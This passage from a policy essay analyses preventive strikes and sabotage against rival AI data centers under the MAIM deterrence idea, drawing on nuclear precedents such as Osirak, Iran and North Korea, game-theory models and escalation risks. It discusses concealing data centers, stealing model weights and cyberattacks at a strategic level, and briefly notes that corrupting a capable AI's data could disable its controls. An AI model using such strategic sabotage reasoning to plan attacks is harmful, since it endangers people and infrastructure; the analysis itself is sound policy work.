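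The finding about retaliation seems to contradict the decision on North Korea in 1994. One explanation is that most countries still developing nuclear weapons have none to retaliate with, so the data are weak evidence about nuclear retaliation. The six cases below are too few for statistical analysis, but they show how each target could have retaliated.

| Target | Nuclear weapons | Other ways to retaliate | Attacked? |
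|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | None | Few, because it was fighting Iran | Yes |
| Syria, 2007 | None | Missiles, which it did not use | Yes |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | None | Missiles and drones | Yes |
| China, 1964 | None | A very large army | No |
| China, 1969 | A small arsenal | A very large army | No |
| North Korea, 1994 | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two | Artillery within range of Seoul | No |

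No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons program to stop it. The two partial exceptions are the missiles Iraq fired toward Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and Ukraine's 2025 drone strikes on Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Iraq and Ukraine were already at war and under attack, and neither could have hoped to stop its enemy from developing nuclear weapons.

A preventive strike on Chinese or American data centers would therefore have no precedent among these cases. In the closest one, in 1969, the Soviet Union did not attack China even though it had far more nuclear weapons. But Fuhrmann and Kreps's work is a reason not to rule out such a strike, because it suggests that governments will accept heavy losses to stop a threat they consider grave enough. In 1964, American officials did not consider a Chinese bomb that grave a threat. A government convinced that its rival's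 superintelligence would end its independence might decide differently.

### Uranium and weights

Enriched uranium and model weights can both survive the destruction of the expensive machines that produced them. Uranium at 60 percent has already received about 99 percent of the work it needs to reach 90 percent, by the standard measure of enrichment effort. Destroying Iran's centrifuges in 2025 could not undo that work, just as destroying a data center after a training run doesn't undo the training.

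A model's weights are much harder to eliminate than uranium. Iran has a fixed quantity of uranium, and each bomb would use up about a tenth of it. Iranians would have to carry cylinders out through a tunnel entrance, in view of foreign satellites, to recover what is buried at Isfahan. A two-terabyte file of weights can be copied over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour, and the original stays in place. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and watch technicians dilute it, but a government that promised to delete a stolen model could not prove that it had kept no copy.

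Two bombing campaigns left most of Iran's uranium in place, even though the attackers knew roughly where it was. An attacker is far less likely to destroy every copy of a valuable file than to destroy a uranium stockpile.

In one respect, an attacker could gain more from delaying an AI program than a nuclear one, because AI models go out of date. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so Iran's stock will be as useful in ten years as it is today. Ord estimates that a stolen model loses most of its value if the thief cannot use it for a year. A delay of less than a year looks disappointing in Iran's case, because a bomb would be just as useful when it was finished. In an AI race where the leader is only six to nine months ahead, the same delay could decide who reaches a new capability first, provided that the attacker's own AI program kept advancing.

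### Centrifuges and chips

Iran had to make its own centrifuges, and the 2025 attacks also severely damaged its ability to make more. It cannot openly buy replacements because other governments control their export, and no company rents centrifuges out. A country that loses its AI chips can buy or rent others, though this would be harder for China than for the United States.

The two industries also differ in size. After decades of work, Iran had nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at its three known enrichment plants. Huawei alone makes many times that number of AI chips every year. An attack on AI compute comparable to destroying all three plants would have to hit dozens of campuses, with new ones opening every few months.

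Iraq's response in the 1980s is a better guide to how a country might rebuild. Iraq switched to a technology that was harder for outsiders to see. An AI developer could likewise move from one large campus to many small clusters, accept slower training and put more effort into efficient algorithms. It could also use the KGB's advice about hiding heat, since heat is the clearest sign of a large data center.

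On Braut-Hegghammer's scale, the United States and China resemble Iran much more than Syria, because they have many skilled researchers and build their own frontier or near-frontier models. But China still depends partly on foreign chips and memory, which gives an attacker some of the advantage that Israel had over Syria.

### Where data centers are easier targets

A large data center is easier to find and damage than an enrichment plant. Nearly all AI campuses are above ground, while Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran and Ukraine disabled data centers with drones that could not have damaged Fordow. A gigawatt campus also needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant, which makes it harder to bury or disguise.

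Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it started operating, and a later attack could have spread radioactive contamination around Baghdad. Bombing a data center does not release radioactive material, so an attacker could wait until it was running without that risk, though more people would probably depend on its services by then.

These advantages make a strike more likely to destroy the building, but they don't help an attacker judge whether it is worth destroying. That judgment was easier in the nuclear cases because physicists agree on roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and before June 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram. There is no comparable measure of how close an AI developer is to superintelligence.

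### Treaty breach and lawful business

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build nuclear weapons. On June 12, 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. The finding gave other governments a recognized rule for judging Iran's conduct, though it didn't authorize anyone to bomb the country.

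No treaty prohibits countries from training frontier models. Most developers are companies that sell their services openly, and the United States, which would be accusing China, has the most of this business. In this respect, a data center is closer to Osirak, a declared reactor that Iraq had bought legally and that inspectors visited. The Security Council condemned Israel for bombing it.

After the bombing, outsiders also lost information that nuclear inspections had given them. By June 2026, the IAEA had no information on the state of Iran's enriched uranium (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, thinks most of the uranium is still at Isfahan, but he has only satellite images as evidence (Lederer, *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is at the Isfahan Site*, 2026).

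Outsiders learn about Chinese AI largely from models that companies publish, papers by their researchers and satellite images of buildings that nobody has tried very hard to hide. China has no international AI inspectors to expel, but after an attack its government could end the publishing within days and start hiding the buildings. The United States would then know less about the surviving program than it knew about Chinese AI before the attack.

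## Whether the threat of a strike can restrain a rival

A government may not need to bomb a rival's data centers if the rival believes it would. This is the central idea of MAIM, in which fear of sabotage keeps states from racing to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to make the standoff safer. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to one another, so that a first act of sabotage would be read as a warning instead of the start of a war. They would disclose what their data centers are doing, first through talks and later through inspections. They would also put the data centers far from cities, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "city avoidance," a term from nuclear strategy.

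An attack on a remote data center would kill fewer people, so the victim would have less reason to escalate and a leader would find the attack easier to order. Building data centers in remote places therefore makes the threat of a strike more believable, but also makes a strike more likely if the threat fails.

### Three premises and their probabilities

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage, though the same logic applies to other pairs of rivals.

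1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China will act, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If China acts, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes.

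| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

By these numbers, the United States backs down in three of every five cases, and even in those, China has already attacked. A threat that worked perfectly would make an attack unnecessary. Delaney notes that the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected China to act and expected to back down itself.

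He thinks the United States would probably back down because Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also agree to limit its own AI in return. But an American president might see any concession as giving in to blackmail.

#### How much the estimate could change

Two readers who commented on Delaney's essay disagreed with his numbers in opposite directions. One doubted that China's aging party leaders would ever feel sure that American AI threatened their rule, because Chinese technology executives could always assure them that China was only slightly behind. Halving Delaney's first probability to 35 percent would halve his final result to about 13 percent.

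The other reader put the first premise at 90 percent and the third at 70. For the second, the reader thought China was 95 percent likely to use milder methods such as cyberattacks, but only about 20 percent likely to strike directly. Multiplying the three gives 60 percent for the milder methods and 13 percent for strikes (the reader wrote 17). The case for MAIM may therefore rest mostly on cyberattacks, with strikes as an unlikely last resort.

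The same reader thought the premises were highly correlated. Delaney calls them largely independent, but his calculation doesn't require that. He defines the second and third probabilities as conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them is correct however closely the premises are linked. Correlation causes an error only if he actually judged each premise on its own. In that case, premises with probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent could have a combined probability anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

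Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one in which both governments take superintelligence very seriously and one in which neither does. The probability that China expects to lose its power is 95 percent in the first and 45 percent in the second, and the probability that it acts is 85 percent in the first and 35 percent in the second. The averages are still 70 and 60 percent. If taking superintelligence seriously also makes the United States more willing to back down (85 percent in the first future and 35 percent in the second), the chance that all three premises hold is 37 percent. If it makes the United States less willing (35 percent in the first and 85 percent in the second), the chance is 21 percent. Either could happen, because leaders who believe in superintelligence may fear it more or want it more.

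### Why the threat of delay may not be enough

*Refining MAIM*, the MIRI essay, distinguishes two ways to deter a rival. A state can threaten to make the rival's project fail (denial) or to make the rival suffer even if the project succeeds (punishment). Denial is usually the less dangerous threat, and it is the main one in MAIM. But Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object that a rival has little to lose by ignoring a threat of denial, because stopping would mean giving up its AI program, and the worst that sabotage can do is take that program away.

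A formula makes the objection more precise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it for a country considering a nuclear first strike, but it also fits a country considering a race. Suppose an AI project costs I and has a probability π of surviving sabotage. Success brings a prize worth V, while failure brings a punishment D. Racing breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

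so the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D) / π. The table measures everything in multiples of the project's cost.

| Chance that the project survives | Prize needed if there is no punishment | Prize needed if the punishment is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 22 |
| 10% | 10 | 190 |

Even if sabotage works nine times out of ten, racing is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than ten times the project's cost. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would value it far more than that. To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten punishment as well as sabotage, perhaps by attacking targets unrelated to AI. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and warns that punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

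The formula assumes that a country loses nothing by stopping its program, which is reasonable only if its rival stops too. A country that stopped while its rival continued might lose far more than the money it had spent. China would therefore have to offer to limit its own program as well as make threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that threats can be useful even against a rival that races anyway. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project instead of on research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid the worst sabotage. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would know its intentions. This is a fair answer, but it is a weaker claim than the original, because the rival would still be racing, though more slowly.

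They also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence because it depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. That precedent is discouraging, because Iran kept enriching uranium under threat for years and the United States eventually bombed it in two wars.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that an AGI race is less stable than a nuclear standoff because the loser could not strike back. This conclusion assumes that AGI would give the winner absolute dominance. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals would survive, a winner that tried to conquer its rival would still face nuclear retaliation, and the loser would have less reason to act in desperation.

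### Red lines and small steps

For a threat to work, the rival has to know what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A country could advance in steps too small to justify a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. Compute that triples in a year grows by less than 10 percent a month, so no single month would look like a decisive change.

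Hendrycks's own red line, fully automated AI research, has the same weakness. MIRI expects the transition to be gradual, with each new model doing a little more of the researchers' work. Leading companies also openly expect their AI to help build its successors. The red line would in effect forbid this, so a government that tried to respect the line would face strong resistance at home.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American grid. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft but would probably behave more aggressively if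 it knew that none would.

Both examples are weaker than they look, because a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border is visible, and the victim can decide afterward whether it was serious enough to answer. A government watching a rival's AI might not see the event, for the same reasons that intelligence for a strike is so poor. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague as a red line and want governments to keep clarifying their limits through talks. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage could show that the rival has gone too far.

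Inspections would help, but MIRI sees a circular problem in demanding them under threat. A state would threaten sabotage to gain access, but it needs access to know whether its rival has crossed the line that justifies sabotage. MIRI would avoid this by drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or building large data centers, which outsiders can observe. Governments would then have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

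MIRI's treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also states the threat of force openly. Similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken, but the draft's writers think being explicit improves deterrence and lets them specify when force is acceptable.

### Threats that cost too much to carry out

A rival may understand the red line and still think the threat is a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem. They cite the US government's 2018 nuclear policy review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Even hacking an American AI project could therefore lead to nuclear war, and a missile attack would be riskier still. China's leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

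Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid also implies that a state that wanted to sabotage AI could itself be deterred. If vague American threats have protected the grid, they might protect American data centers too.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. In an essay for Geopolitics of AGI, he writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The July 2026 model of strikes on compute assumes several dozen targets, so his figure may be too high. But hitting even several dozen would use a large share of American long-range missiles, and China has no conventional force that could hit that many targets in the United States.

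The usual argument that such a threat can be believed relies on an escalation ladder. China could begin with covert acts that it could deny, then show by each further step that it was serious. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can discourage a race even if nobody knows who did it. This makes threats of hacking fairly believable, but threats of bombing less so, because a government that sees its rival stop short of missiles for a year may conclude that the rival will never use them.

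The United States could also try to make China back down first. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centers and conceals its progress. If China had already publicly committed to sabotage, each government would have promised to attack unless the other gave way.

Russia may be harder to deter than China. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason to sabotage leading AI projects because it has little hope of competing with them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might even prefer preventive war if it could not disrupt the leader's work or steal its models.

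### Hardening and dispersal

A threat to sabotage AI projects also gets weaker as they become harder to reach. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting them would be slow and expensive. Frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a developer that stopped to fix all its weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

The second reader of Delaney's essay instead expects training to require less hardware over time. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide the chips for such a run in an ordinary building. The reader therefore expects mutual sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most, until projects become too small to find or too secure to disrupt.

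Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to leave their AI projects vulnerable on purpose. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that a state could also threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center.

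The 2026 strikes have made such restraint less likely. The UAE is considering underground buildings because Iran attacked its data centers, not because it wants to win a race to superintelligence. A rival could not easily tell a campus hardened against drones from one hardened to defeat MAIM. It would also be hard to ask any owner to leave expensive buildings undefended.

Mazarr argues instead that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which made such a strike pointless. He therefore wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and to promise formally not to attack China's. Both readings of the Cold War are partly right, because the superpowers left their cities exposed but protected enough of their missiles to retaliate. An AI data center resembles a city, as something valuable that a rival can threaten,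 but it also resembles a missile because it may produce the weapon that the rival fears.

Hardening data centers against hackers and saboteurs but not missiles could be worse than protecting them against all three or none. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then rely entirely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Governments would have lost the milder options, cyberattacks and sabotage, that were supposed to come first.

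### Whether threats speed up an arms race

Threats may also increase the fear that drives the race. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other's AI with near-paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that either government yet expected a sudden, decisive shift. Chinese experts mostly regarded the competition as gradual and cared as much about deploying AI as about having the best model.

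China won't threaten American AI unless it believes that American superintelligence would be disastrous for it. Delaney therefore says that supporters of MAIM might favor raising China's concern about a race, among other policies. But a more worried Chinese government would also have more reason to put its own AI program under military control or to attack early.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they did to Arnold, that the danger comes from the race itself, and add that agreed limits would make sabotage less chaotic. Their argument is strongest if a race is already under way. If Mazarr is right that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one side wins, a public doctrine of sabotage could cause a crisis that would not otherwise happen.

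Promises of restraint, like those Patell and Guest consider, can make a threat more effective, because a rival has no reason to stop if it expects an attack anyway. Delaney suggests the unusual commitment of training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the US government would accept such a strict limit on itself.

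### Sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model what the United States and China would do if each followed its own interests. In the simplest version of this RAND model, the two countries choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but both choose sabotage because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

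The invented payoffs below have the same structure. The first number in each pair is for the United States and the second for China.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more from sabotage than from cooperation. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if China sabotages. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 1 each. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone, so mutual sabotage is an equilibrium.

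Playing such a game repeatedly often makes cooperation possible, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment later. Suppose each country would respond to a single betrayal by sabotaging in every later round. With these payoffs, cooperation can then last if the chance of another round is always at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one in three.

Root finds that repetition, the option of a preemptive strike, and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce all make the AGI race less stable. The invented game suggests how a wonder weapon could ruin cooperation. If a one-sided betrayal could lead to such a weapon and was therefore worth 20 instead of 4, cooperation would require the chance of another round to be at least (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or 89 percent. A country that put the chance of someone winning outright in each round above about 11 percent would do better to betray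 its rival now.

Root's last version adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, which could make cooperation possible. In the invented game, suppose both countries lose 2 whenever either one sabotages. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets only 2, while each gets 3 if both cooperate. But a country that expects sabotage still does better to sabotage too, because it gets −1 instead of −2. Shared danger therefore helps only if each country trusts the other to cooperate or can check that it does.

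In Root's simplest game, the two countries actually sabotage each other, whereas MAIM is supposed to make them stop racing. *Refining MAIM* reports a similar result from two tabletop games with human players, Superintelligence Rising and one based on *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, only more slowly. Its author had never seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, but it suggests that years of low-level sabotage are more likely than a mutual decision to hold back.

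### Easy to sabotage, easy to rob

To disrupt a rival's training run remotely, a state needs weaknesses in the rival's computer networks, and a thief can use the same weaknesses to copy the model. The weaker cybersecurity that Delaney suggests to supporters of MAIM would therefore make missile strikes less likely but theft more likely.

Theft of model weights by a rival might even make a strike less likely. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls such theft a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between two countries. If China could copy each new American model, it would have less reason to fear permanent American dominance, though its smaller supply of chips would still hold it back.

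Weak security would also help criminals, terrorists and smaller states, which a balance between Washington and Beijing cannot restrain. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that the United States and China might therefore be better off if both had strong security, even against each other. Each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded, though it might occasionally want to interfere with them. He adds that truly secure AI chips may require designs that researchers test in public, so the choice may be between security for both countries and security for neither.

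A data center in open country with excellent network security could protect its model weights from hackers and still be easy to bomb. *Against racing to AGI* describes this arrangement as very unstable because it leaves rivals with few ways to interfere short of an attack.

Brundage also mentions the possibility of selling advanced chips on condition that the buyer accepts verification, perhaps with a remote off-switch that the seller could use if the buyer broke the rules. This would let a government stop a project without bombing it or leaving its networks open to thieves. But the United States and its partners supply most of the world's advanced chips, so the switch would give Washington power over Chinese projects and Beijing almost none over American ones.

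## How a strike could lead to great-power war

A government that bombs a rival's data centers cannot control how the rival responds, even if it limits the first attack. Stokes, quoted by Wilkins, writes that bombing would cross a threshold "that heretofore has not been crossed" between the United States and China. The nearest precedent is probably the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologized and called it a mistake, and China did not respond with force. A government that fired several dozen missiles at data centers could not plausibly call the attack a mistake.

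Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued in a March 2025 commentary, about a week after the MAIM proposal appeared, that MAIM would commit two nuclear powers to starting a war over a condition neither could observe clearly. They added that it would reward haste, because a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. Its rival would therefore have a reason to strike early, on worse evidence. Mazarr later restated these objections in his essay for Geopolitics of AGI.

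### Retaliation against whatever is in reach

The simplest reply to a strike on data centers is to strike the attacker's data centers, as Ukraine's response to Russia showed. Mueller doubts that this threat would deter a country that is losing the AI race. Such a country might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen," since the leader has more to lose. He therefore expects a state that wants to deter attacks on its AI to threaten something worse than an equal loss.

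If the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent, and each destroys nine tenths of the other's, the United States would have about 7 percent of the original total left and China 1 percent. Other countries, with the remaining 18 percent, would have more than twice as much as the two combined. China would still be behind the United States, but the American project it feared would be mostly destroyed.

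China could not easily carry out its half of this exchange, because its conventional weapons cannot reach most of the largest American campuses. It would have to choose targets within reach, such as American bases in Japan and Guam, satellites, or American-owned data centers in Asia. Hu Xijin's list of retaliation targets includes the bases and the data centers.

If China responded to an American strike on its data centers by firing a missile at an American base in Japan, it would also be attacking Japan, which has a defense treaty with the United States. The missile would probably kill American troops, whereas the original strike might have killed only a few Chinese technicians. The president would then be under pressure to retaliate for those deaths, regardless of what had happened to the data centers. Within a day, a conflict over computing could grow into a war over American alliances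 in Asia, even if each government thought its own response was proportionate.

### Clearing a path for the bombers

A cruise missile raid on coastal data centers might not require any other attacks. Bombing dozens of inland sites would probably require first destroying air defenses and the command posts that direct them. The victim would see its defenses collapsing before it knew that the data centers were the target.

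The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied a similar problem, a conventional war between the United States and China, in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She found that an American conventional campaign would threaten much, but not all, of China's nuclear arsenal, because some of the targets also protect or support nuclear forces. She gave even more weight to how Chinese leaders would interpret the campaign. If they concluded that Washington was trying to disarm them, they might see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

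In a war already under way, such as one over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would at least know what the fighting was about. A surprise attack on data centers would give them less evidence of the attacker's aims. They could also mistake the target. In recent years China has built three large fields of missile silos, in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, and the government has promoted computing hubs in Gansu and Inner Mongolia. For part of the flight, bombers heading for a hub would look much like bombers heading for the silos.

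An attacker can reduce the risk of war by hitting only a few coastal sites and leaving air defenses alone. But in the July 2026 model of strikes on compute, an attack on two or three sites delays the rival very little. The larger attack that might delay it by a year or more is also the one most likely to look like the start of a general war.

### Damage to systems that also serve nuclear forces

In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment explains how a conventional attack can endanger nuclear weapons without hitting them. Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker may hit one only to win the conventional fight, but the victim still loses part of its nuclear warning or command system.

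Acton describes three ways that damage to a state's nuclear command and warning systems could lead to nuclear use. The state may read the damage as preparation for a nuclear attack. It may fear losing the ability to retaliate and use its weapons while it still can. Or it may fear losing the sensors it needs to find and intercept the enemy's nuclear weapons, and attack those weapons while the sensors still work. The last danger applies mainly to the United States, which has more means of destroying an enemy's missiles. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among those that might lead to a nuclear response.

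A data center could become one of these shared systems. Rehman writes in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that the United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 250 separate systems, with varying amounts of automation. The general in charge of those forces told Congress in March 2025 that AI would help them understand a situation faster and speed up human decisions. It is unclear how much these forces will depend on AI or which computers it will run on. An attacker trying to destroy a training cluster could also destroy computers that analyze missile warnings, and might not find out until the victim reacted.

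Rehman also considers whether the United States could deliberately link AI to nuclear weapons by declaring that its nuclear umbrella covers some computing infrastructure in wartime. Without such a declaration, he thinks, the private companies that own most of this infrastructure could become "a dangerous seam in its deterrent." The declaration might discourage an attack, but if it failed, an American president would have to choose between using nuclear weapons over an attack on data centers and showing that the threat was empty.

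He suggests that an attack that corrupts the data or sensors of a very capable AI might also disable whatever keeps it under control. Governments that understood this danger might agree, openly or tacitly, not to interfere with AI systems connected to nuclear forces.

### A missile that might be nuclear

A country under attack cannot tell whether an incoming warhead is nuclear or conventional. This problem affects shorter-range weapons as well as intercontinental missiles. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry either kind of warhead, and American B-2 bombers can carry either kind of bomb. The US Navy retired its nuclear Tomahawks more than a decade ago, but it is developing another nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

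Acton has since warned of a related danger that arises before China launches a missile. An attacker might see trucks carrying DF-26 missiles leave their base, assume China was preparing conventional retaliation, and bomb them. If the missiles were nuclear, the attacker would have unknowingly destroyed part of China's deterrent.

Leaders have usually waited when a warning was unclear. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who waited, and the rocket fell near Spitsbergen. But Russia and the United States were on good terms then, and nothing else suggested an attack. A Chinese leader who learned of approaching missiles while data centers were already burning would have much more reason to fear a nuclear attack.

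A country with well-protected nuclear forces can wait to retaliate until the first warhead lands. For decades, China planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. According to the US Defense Department, it is now building the satellites and radars it needs to launch its missiles on warning, before incoming warheads land. This would protect the missiles from a surprise attack, but it would leave China's leaders only minutes to decide whether a strike on data centers was the start of a nuclear attack.

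### A country that expects to lose everything

The routes to war described so far mostly involve mistakes. The attacked government could also understand the strike correctly and escalate anyway, because it expected to lose everything if it did nothing.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford start from two assumptions made by Americans who favor racing to superintelligence: that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both are true, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous. A superintelligence that could disable nuclear forces would end a nuclear power's ability to deter attack. China or Russia would therefore rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers and chip factories behind it.

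By their account, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely because the project would need so much energy, equipment and staff. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race, which would require the two countries to be so close that neither could slow down for safety.

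They also describe a dilemma about secrecy. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the project doesn't give the United States much of a lead, but if they can't, China has a stronger reason to use force. The measures that keep spies out also tend to concentrate the project in one place, where a single attack could do more damage.

Katzke and Futerman do not defend the assumptions behind their argument, so their conclusion is only as strong as those assumptions. They do cite some evidence from a war game that Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed about a race to transformative AI. In that game, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The games that MIRI describes mostly produced covert sabotage, which suggests that the rules and the players' beliefs affect the result considerably.

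The victim's desperation can also make the attacker desperate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the Cold War rule that a country attacking a nuclear power could expect destruction in a second strike. If China believed that American AI would soon make a Chinese second strike impossible, it would see the loss of its data centers as the loss of its last chance to catch up. Its nuclear weapons would be more useful then than at any later time. American leaders who understood this might fear a Chinese nuclear attack and consider striking China's missiles first.

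Fearon thinks this kind of reciprocal fear, in an intense crisis or at the start of a war, is more likely to lead to nuclear use than a planned first strike, because he thinks few leaders would see enough to gain from one. His broader argument also gives a struck country a reason not to panic. If AI can't eliminate its nuclear forces, it can lose every data center and still be safe from conquest. It could then use those forces to bargain, by threatening or taking steps that raise the risk of nuclear war until the attacker stops. This would avoid immediate disaster but would hardly contain the conflict.

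### Reasons a war might stay limited

The best reason to expect restraint is that both governments would be terrified of nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think this fear could also make an attack more likely, because a government that expects its rival to hold back might risk a cyberattack or a conventional missile strike. But the victim would still fear nuclear war when deciding how to respond.

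Mueller's paper also notes strong historical evidence that countries do not start wars by accident. A misread radar signal puts pressure on leaders, but someone still has to order an attack. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel reviewed Chinese writings and interviewed Chinese strategists. They found widespread doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it started, which would make Chinese leaders reluctant to use even one nuclear weapon. But the same strategists were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not turn nuclear, so they might overlook the warning signs. American experts worried more about unintended nuclear use but were more hopeful that it could be kept limited.

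An attacker could reduce the risk of a wider war by killing very few people. Data centers have few staff for their size, and Ukraine's strike on the Yandex site at Sasovo hurt nobody. Striking a site still under construction could kill many more people, since it may have thousands of workers. The attacker could also announce the attack when it launched the missiles. Cruise missiles fired from a safe distance would take roughly an hour to arrive, which is long enough to evacuate a building but not to remove a hundred thousand chips. The warning would also alert air defenses, so the attacker would need to fire more missiles.

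In June 2025, Iran gave warning before retaliating for the American bombing of its nuclear sites. The United States had dropped 14 of its heaviest bombs, and Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Nobody died, President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. But Iran's retaliation was a gesture that both sides could treat as the end of the matter. Bombing data centers is meant to do lasting damage, and the victim would have to accept that loss to end the matter there.

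The attacker would also find it hard to prove that its aims were limited. It would have to say which sites it would leave alone, and the victim would have to believe it while the bombing continued. The victim would be more likely to believe a promise of restraint if the attack were a single raid with a declared end, but the largest delays to its AI development require a long campaign.

#### An offer to stop racing

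An attacker that offered to halt its own superintelligence project would remove the victim's most serious fear, which is that the attacker will use the victim's delay to build an unbeatable weapon. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if China threatened the United States' AI, the United States would do better to concede some AI development in a negotiated slowdown on both sides than to fight a war. A similar bargain might stop a war after the first strike.

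Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to explain why such a bargain is possible. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because even the winner might lose control of its AI, provoke a war or lose its democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, because each country wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

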